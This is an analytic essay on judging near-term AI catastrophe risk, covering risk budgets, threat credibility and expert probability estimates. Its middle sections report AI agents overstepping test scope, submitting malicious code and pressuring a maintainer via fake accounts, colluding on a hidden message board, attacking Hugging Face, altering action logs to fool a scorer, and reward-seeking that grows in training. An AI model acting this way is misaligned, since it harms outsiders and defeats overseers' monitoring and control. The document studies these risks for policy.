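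Space agencies have already faced the same difficulty. Guidelines for disposing of satellites, which Ailor (2020) describes, accept a re-entry if the risk of a casualty is below 1 in 10,000. That limit applies to each object separately, but companies now plan constellations of thousands of satellites. The US Federal Aviation Administration projected 0.6 casualties a year by 2035 if the constellations grow as expected and debris from Starlink satellites survives re-entry, according to *SpaceX counters FAA claims that its reentering Starlink satellites could hurt or kill people*. SpaceX, which operates Starlink, disputes the figure. But 6,000 re-entries a year, each at the limit, would also give an expected 0.6 casualties a year.

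### Converting between periods

A probability of catastrophe means little without a period. If the hazard is constant, a probability *p* over *T* years corresponds to an annual probability of

1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*).

For a 10% risk over ten years, this gives 1 − 0.9^0.1, or about 1.05% a year. The annual risk is slightly more than a tenth of the ten-year risk because a catastrophe can happen in a later year only if none happened earlier. The table converts three statements in the same way.

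| Constant hazard | Per month | Per year | Over five years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over ten years | 0.09% | 1.05% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 10% over five years | 0.18% | 2.1% | 10% | 19% |
| 1% a month | 1% | 11.4% | 45% | 70% |

The hazard from AI is unlikely to be constant, because it depends on how capable the models are and how well people can control them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) works through a scenario based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI goes from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually every cognitive task in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control during that time. If the hazard were constant, the chance would be about 7.4% a month. In the scenario, it is about 0.5% in the first month, and by the end the hazard rate is so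 high that a full month at that rate would carry a chance of about 70%. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. These numbers illustrate the group's assumptions and are not measurements, but they show that an average can badly misstate the risk in a given month.

The hazard could also fall if safety research succeeds or AI progress stalls. Long-range forecasts are therefore hard to convert into short-range ones. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. If the hazard were constant, that would be about 3.6% per decade. But the forecast is equally compatible with almost all the danger falling in the 2030s, or almost none.

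A regulator should judge training, internal use and deployment together over a stated period, rather than by counting releases. Gan separates the danger of operating a powerful model, which grows with each month of use, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, which depends on the size of the advance. A count of releases misses the growing danger from a model that stays in use for years. A company could also manipulate the count by dividing one large advance into ten small releases.

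### What "near-term" should mean

A catastrophe is best called near-term if it would become irreversible within ten years of the decision. For a decision made in December 2026, that means by the end of 2036. The definition uses irreversibility because deaths could come much later, or never. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* contrasts late markers of a takeover, such as a billion deaths, with early ones, such as a chief executive being unable to switch off the company's own data centre. Governments may have lost the power to intervene long before a late marker appears. Early markers are vaguer and harder to agree on, but they appear while intervention is still possible.

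Five years is too short a period for judging these risks. The AI Futures Project's members have median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering, and each allows for substantial uncertainty. If that happened at the end of 2030 and the most dangerous period came 18 months later, a five-year period would end before it began. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used the five years from 2025 to 2030. It reports that experts gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes to 18 of 24 risks if business continued as usual. But "catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so adjusting the estimates for a different period would not give a probability of extinction.

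The problem with a very long window is that it includes dangers that later governments will understand better and can still prevent. The case that AI progress will stall is also much weaker over a thousand years than over ten. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, over which it is hard to believe that technical barriers would hold. They accept that obstacles such as a shortage of human training data may matter more over the next few decades.

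The ten-year window is a convention. It is long enough to pass legislation and for new institutions to start work, and short enough that many of the companies and officials involved can already be identified. Dangers in the eleventh year still matter, and the next annual review will cover them because the window moves forward each year. A decision made today that would lock in one of those later dangers needs attention in the current review.

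### Risk budgets, review points and policies

A risk budget sets a limit for the whole activity and divides it among the parts. *CENTRY* (2026) gives a formula for a single AI system,

*B* = *B*(D) + *B*(H) + *B*(M),

where the terms on the right are the maximum risks allowed for its datasets, hardware and models. The system is acceptable only if its total risk *R* is no greater than *B*. A government could use the same sum for companies and years. A budget of 1% for the industry's 100 releases would allow each about 0.01%, a tenth of the risk in the opening example.

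Adding the allowances is safe even if models share the same faults, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances. But the sum must include harm from systems interacting, which Caputo and colleagues say is hard to determine. They also warn that estimates for some AI risks have unacceptably large error bars. If assessors can only show that each release carries less than a 0.1% risk, a 1% budget covers ten releases and has no room for an eleventh, even if its actual risk is far lower.

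The AI Futures Project suggests a monthly cap on existential risk of roughly 1% per company, derived from a 40% total across three companies. If all three used their full allowance every month, the total risk would be about 42% over 18 months and about 60% over 30 months. Slowing down could therefore increase the danger under a monthly cap alone, so the cap needs to be paired with a limit on total risk.

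Companies can't set that total for one another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers' safety frameworks mostly judge risks individually and often have no criterion for the total. It notes that the Federal Aviation Administration, not airlines or manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aviation accidents. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* reports that government agencies commonly do the same for nuclear energy, food and medicines. The 166 experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. A legislature could set the total after public consultation, a regulator could allocate it, and each board could manage its company's share. A national budget doesn't cover foreign developers, so a minister has to subtract their estimated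 risk from it or negotiate a shared budget.

Fixed review points address the temptation to allow just one more release. Caputo and colleagues recommend assessing systems repeatedly, from before training until after deployment. Reviews scheduled only by date are too infrequent if AI progress accelerates. In Gan's scenario, the hazard is below his proposed ceiling at an annual review in month 12, exceeds it in month 13, and peaks in month 18, six months before the next review. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes reports at regular intervals and also when computing power increases or worrying capabilities appear. Its checkpoints require a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to proceed. A board can schedule such reviews for its own company, but a regulator needs statutory power to make them binding. The *International AI Safety Report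 2026* (2026) found no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept risk before a release. Reviewers also have to consider the coming decade each time, or they will keep approving each step separately.

The third remedy is to choose a policy for the whole series in advance. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that may know more than its regulator and care less about harm to others. They study a speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up a technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives. This gives the regulator the best guaranteed result whatever the company knows or wants. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would still have reason to follow at every later stage. It helps with bygone risks because enforcement doesn't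 depend on punishing a company for dangers that never materialised. But the cap maximises expected benefit and doesn't by itself keep the ten-year risk below a chosen figure, so a government that wants both has to add the risk budget as a constraint. A board can adopt a speed limit for its own models, but only a government, or several acting together, can impose one on the industry.

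## Test whether the threat is credible

A precautionary rule needs a way to exclude merely imagined threats. Otherwise it forbids every option, as Jonas's ban does. We can imagine a chess program murdering its opponents, but nobody can explain how it would, since it can only output moves. A credible threat has a specified causal pathway and some supporting evidence. Decision-makers should check for both before they estimate a probability, because a percentage means little if nobody can describe how the harm would happen.

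### What makes a threat credible

An assessor starts by writing the pathway down as a chain of links, all of which have to hold for the harm to occur. Each link needs support of its own, because strong evidence for one does nothing for the others. The chain also has to fit what people already know about computers, companies and governments. So far this resembles Resnik's idea of a plausible threat. But the evidence must also be of a kind that could have come out otherwise. Bayes' rule shows why:

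odds of *H* after the evidence = odds of *H* before × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*),

where *H* is the hypothesis and *E* the evidence. If *E* is equally probable whether or not *H* is true, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were. A chatbot that announces a plan to rule the world is weak evidence of danger, because a harmless model that had learned from science fiction could produce the same sentence.

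How much evidence we need before taking a threat seriously depends partly on what is at stake. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that the worse a potential failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. One of Price's examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before the launch, engineers warned that cold could make its seals fail. Managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the agency put it at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a crude upper bound on acceptable risk taken from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights.

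Price is right that an assessor should accept weaker evidence for a threat of extinction than for a software fault. But severity cannot make up for a missing link in the pathway, or the chess program would also count as a credible threat. Price also advises listening to experts about new risks, which helps less when, as Price accepts, major figures disagree. Checking each link at least shows which ones they disagree about.

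### Loss of control over highly capable AI

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A chain that ends in catastrophe looks like this:

1. AI systems become able to carry out long and difficult projects without help.
2. Some of them act against their developers' intentions, even when they have information that should stop them.
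3. People fail to notice, or fail to contain them in time.
4. The systems gain so much control over computers, money or infrastructure that nobody can switch them off.
5. People never recover control, or they die.

### Ability to carry out long projects

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put the best model's horizon at about an hour and found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Bengio and colleagues report similar growth in the length of coding tasks that AI agents can complete reliably, from under ten minutes to about half an hour within a year.

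Between August and October 2026, METR also reviewed internal data at Anthropic, which develops Claude. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI, though with much uncertainty. Outsiders can't check these figures properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

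Critics doubt that time horizons reveal much about real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR itself has listed. A computer could score every task in METR's original set, none involved other agents, and few required the model to economise on a scarce resource. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the charts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that real work is messier and the horizons much shorter. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

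These are good reasons not to treat a time horizon as the length of office work that a model can do unaided. They are weaker reasons to doubt that models can break into computer systems, because in July 2026 AI agents working together broke into a real company's systems, outside any benchmark. The evidence for this link is strong about the direction of change but uncertain about its pace.

### Acting against developers' intentions

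Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's output and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may therefore learn to do what the grader rewards, which is not always what the developer wants. Such a model is hard to tell apart from one that has learned to do what the developer wants, because both behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

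Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team, from OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and further trained two copies of each on different invented documents. One copy of each learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The team then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

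If the grader's preferences made no difference, both copies should have broken the promise about equally often. In an earlier version of the model, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task broke it 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. In a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A control supports the interpretation, because on coding tasks the grader's influence tended to rise during training, while the models' preference between two other authorities in conflict changed comparatively little.

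These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the percentages don't describe a product that people use. The trend also varied between tasks, and some models recognised the set-up as a test. The experiment supports a mechanism by which ordinary training can produce a model that behaves well only while it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. A model that seeks high scores isn't necessarily seeking power. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in the extreme case it might try to seize the grading process, but they did not test that.

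Evidence from outside the laboratory came in the same month, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing whether models could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models were off. UK AISI found that agents went beyond the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those involved Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to approved organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world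 harm.

Mythos 5 may have attacked the maintainer because it mistook them for part of the exercise, which would be an innocent explanation. Its written reasoning described the people it was attacking as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the task with simulated responses in place of the real internet. They restarted it just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real and uninvolved person. If a factual mistake had caused the attack, enough of this information should have stopped it.

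After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. An added section that explicitly ruled out the attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

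Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often justified itself with observations that were just as likely if the maintainer was real, such as a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project. By Bayes' rule, such a file is not evidence either way. All the invalid justifications the team found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue.

The team then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how widespread the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% of runs or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model stated in its reasoning that the responses it was getting were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, which suggests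 that developers may be able to correct the fault. But those models also recognised more often that the scenario was a test of whether they would act as their developers intended. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

The experiment and the incident together support the second link well. In both, the models overstepped while trying to complete a task or satisfy a grader, and nothing in either suggests a plan against humanity. The pathway doesn't require such a plan, because a model that disregards a prohibition to finish its task may also disregard people who try to stop it.

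### Failure to notice or contain

The largest incident of 2026 began on July 8, when OpenAI started launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, and had accidentally given some of them impossible exercises. Many of the agents with impossible exercises looked for a way to cheat and found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

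Around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained the ability to run code on its servers. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, and less to steal the answers. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in. Some agents also risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

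The agents also tried to mislead the system they believed was checking them, although that check did not exist. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small alterations. In every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than a person.

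Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off access on July 13, though many of the agents' runs had already stopped on July 12 for reasons the investigators don't know. By then the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer. But OpenAI reported that its agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that they compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure after July 13. The investigation did not cover those events, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

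Motivated reasoning makes detection harder, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept the justifications in it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company. Formal plans for containment are also weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped". The scores rate written commitments, so a company may do more in practice than it has promised.

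Some evidence points the other way. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models in scenarios they could not reliably distinguish from real use, and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Agents that overstep in hacking exercises may therefore behave well in other work, and Järviniemi and colleagues make no claim about behaviour outside cybersecurity. Still, these events show that developers can fail for days to contain their agents, though not that such a failure would last.

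### From loss of control to catastrophe

There is no direct evidence for the last two links, only argument. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Their conclusion predates the July incidents and uses evidence published before December 2025. Even in those incidents, people could still end runs and close accounts. For an irreversible takeover, AI systems would have to survive a determined effort by companies and governments to shut them down.

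Extinction requires more, and sceptics object that people who warn of it seldom specify how it would happen. The data centres that run AI depend on people to operate power stations, make chips and carry out repairs. A system that killed everyone would lose that labour unless machines had already replaced it. It would also have to reach dispersed populations that could hide and adapt. No experiment or incident from 2025 or 2026 provides evidence on whether AI could replace that labour or reach those populations.

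*Prospect* magazine published a broader version of this complaint after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that journalists assumed AI developers must know best and didn't ask where such claims come from. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments how news coverage constructs expertise. The criticism is fair to anyone who treats a developer's forecast as proof, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an authority on whether societies survive. But it doesn't undermine the experiments, because other people can examine their designs and results regardless of who ran them.

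The objection about extinction is partly right. The route from loss of control to the death of every human is still too vague to test. Permanent disempowerment needs fewer steps, because a system that people can no longer switch off could leave them alive and keep using their labour. Evidence supports the first three links and the fourth extends measurable trends, so loss of control leading to disempowerment counts as a credible threat. Extinction could follow, but the support for that is much weaker.

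### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People have money to spend mainly because their work is useful, and companies supply what people want to buy. These figures fit the claim but can't establish it, because no economy has run without human labour for comparison.

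The next step is that AI replaces human work and judgment across nearly all fields. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for the complex tasks too. Companies would face pressure to adopt it because their rivals do, copying software is far cheaper than training people, and labour law and payroll taxes apply only to humans. Workers and employers who expect automation would also invest less in skills, which would speed up automation.

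The evidence for this so far is mixed. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Even at Anthropic, staff told METR that AI mainly assists their research rather than contributing fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

Institutions would then have to become less responsive as they needed people less. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, would have little reason to represent its citizens. The argument is coherent, and researchers could test it on states that already live on oil revenue. The last two conditions are that failures in one system weaken the others and that people can't coordinate to reverse the process. For example, companies made rich by automation could use their money to influence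 the laws and public opinion that might otherwise have restrained them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on investment income or state payments, but lose their influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, the only one of the two that could lead to extinction, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems put these resources to more profitable use.

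This theory may be unfalsifiable. Kulveit and colleagues warn that growth and apparent prosperity could mask the loss of influence, so both a boom and a slump might seem to confirm it. Supporters should therefore state in advance what measurable signs would count against it. If labour's share of income stayed near 60% while AI matched people at most cognitive work, that would be strong evidence against the theory. So would repeated cases of governments or companies handing decisions to AI and later taking them back easily.

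By these standards, gradual disempowerment is a credible threat, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for loss of control. It is also harder to fit into a ten-year period, because every step in it depends on how quickly whole societies adopt AI.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out an influential sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools, and they reject treating it as a separate species. They expect its largest effects to take decades, because organisations, habits and laws change slowly. They also doubt that anyone would give an AI system power over something important before it had proved reliable in less critical work. If they are right, a misbehaving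 system would not become uncontrollable, because it would never obtain enough power.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject after the summer's incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They describe their position as a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community, which has largely seen the incidents as a crisis for alignment. Much of the evidence fits a less alarming reading. Mythos 5 reached a real software project because testers had left it with internet access, and OpenAI's agents found one another through a store that was not designed to keep its users apart. Better isolation could have prevented both incidents, and AISI has since tightened its own. Järviniemi and colleagues agree that test environments should prevent harm however the model behaves.

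However, the incidents weaken the assumption that AI systems must earn trust before they receive access. OpenAI and the institute both employ specialists in AI risk, yet both gave agents more freedom than was safe. The agents in the Hugging Face attack also took access that nobody had granted them. Slow adoption also offers less protection against loss of control. A hospital or ministry may need years to reorganise around AI, but a frontier developer uses its newest models immediately, on the computers where a loss of control would probably begin. The normal-technology view is therefore a stronger argument against gradual disempowerment within ten years than against loss of control.

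### Acting before the evidence is complete

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to the risks. Researchers now have solid observations for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but they have to use models, controlled experiments and theory to study risks that depend on future capabilities.

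More testing won't necessarily resolve the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a good result may become less informative as models improve. The comparison of Mythos 5 with its successors has this weakness. A minister who waits for a clean test may find it harder to get one each year.

Finding that a threat is credible justifies looking for the missing evidence, even though it doesn't settle which precaution the minister should take. The minister could, for example, require developers to report incidents and admit outside investigators. The published findings on Hugging Face exist because OpenAI invited the investigators in, and OpenAI kept the right to remove non-public information from their report.

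### A checklist and two common errors

Anyone assessing a pathway to catastrophe can ask:

- Does the account state every step, including the last one?
- What supports each link, and which links rest on argument alone?
- Does any link conflict with what people know about how companies, states or computers work?
- What result would have counted against each link, and has anyone looked for it?
- Does the chain end in extinction, in disempowerment or in harm that people could repair?
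- Could the outcome become irreversible within ten years?

People often mistake vividness for evidence. When agents found the message board, some wrote in their reasoning that they had found others like themselves, and one began with "OH MY GOD!" The line is memorable, but it adds no evidence beyond the number of agents and messages. Detailed scenarios mislead in a similar way, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to be true. A story with ten independent details, each 90% likely, is only about 35% likely.

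The opposite error is to demand proof that could exist only after the catastrophe. Price criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with discussion of "actual risks". If a risk counts as actual only after the harm has occurred, nobody could ever take precautions against extinction. A sceptic can reasonably ask for evidence that AI agents resist shutdown, or that they can keep running outside a developer's computers, because researchers could look for both while people are still in control.

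## Estimate the probability

Expert estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from practically zero to near certainty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientists Yann LeCun, at the low end, and Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates 99%. A minister only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the levels at which a decision would change, not the exact figure. An analyst quoted by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommends setting those levels first.

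### Surveys of AI researchers

The most quoted figure, 5%, comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023 the group invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part. Each participant saw one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

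| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The answers are not very consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the second probability should be no higher than the first, but the second median is twice as high. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The 100-year limit made almost no difference, so respondents either expected nearly all the danger within a century or paid little attention to the limit. The survey had no question about a ten-year period.

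Some researchers object to the survey's questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part because many questions were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. Some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part because the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face suspects that busy senior researchers ignored the invitation.

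In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers the charge of bias. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey. Those who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%. This is good evidence that the figure isn't the result of alarmed people choosing to take part. It doesn't answer van Erven's objection, and Grace accepts that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Grace ran another round in 2024, but the FAQ still lists its results as forthcoming.

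The wording of the question is a more serious problem. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. The low estimates came from people who had first seen the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would have written 0% or 1%, not 5%. That seems right, but wording also had a large effect in the survey. Respondents put an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away when asked for the year, but 34 years away when asked for the probability by certain years.

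*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) argues that asking for probabilities hides the diversity of opinion among researchers. Only 3% of the researchers it surveyed in 2024 named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most. Misuse, misinformation and jobs all ranked higher. But this result is compatible with a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, because someone can hold that estimate and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

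Estimates of the probability depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event on the subject at Harvard a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers, although small changes to the question and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the gap.

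### Forecasting tournaments and panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on existential risks. Some were specialists in a particular risk, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics. The institute rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument, and participants spent months trying to change one another's minds.

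Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) the best exercise of its kind, though they distrust its numbers. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

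Few of them changed their views in response to argument. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to work through their differences. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group ended at a 20% probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

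Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and AI experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more, because trained forecasters have outperformed specialists in other fields, but the tournament results don't support that preference. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This doesn't vindicate the experts' 3% estimate, because predicting test scores is a different skill from predicting extinction. But any low estimate that assumed slow AI progress now needs revising.

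The Forecasting Research Institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered questions about catastrophe between May 19 and June 10, 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines catastrophe as an AI-caused disaster in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

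| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates are the most recent and most carefully specified, but they are for a different outcome from catastrophe as the term is used here. They exclude permanent disempowerment without mass deaths, and they include a disaster that kills a billion people even if the survivors recover.

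The figures are also conditional on the speed of AI progress, so a user has to supply the probability of rapid progress. If rapid progress had a 25% chance and slow progress the other 75%, the combined probability would be about 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented 23% as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected this after readers pointed out that forecasters had instead predicted how the panel would later judge progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups expected AI to have a larger impact on society than they had nine months earlier.

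### Statements by insiders

Some of the highest recent estimates come from people who work on the technology. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as intended, known as alignment science. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), he personally puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judges current models to be low-risk. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *"Sock puppets"*).

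The two statements cover different periods and different outcomes, since people might survive a takeover but not extinction. The word "high" also doesn't specify a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, a figure many safety researchers would call alarming.

Insiders are worth listening to because they have seen models and test results that outsiders haven't. But people who choose to work on AI safety were usually worried before they started, and journalists are more likely to report a frightening estimate than a dull one. So a few individual statements can show that some informed people take a high probability seriously, but not what the typical insider believes.

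### Are such numbers fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. They consider three ways of justifying a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past cases, as insurers do with drivers' accidents, but no past event is similar enough to losing control of a superintelligent machine. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with thousands of observed small impacts to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, agrees that past data are a poor guide. Extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but that estimate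 would apply only to today's technology.

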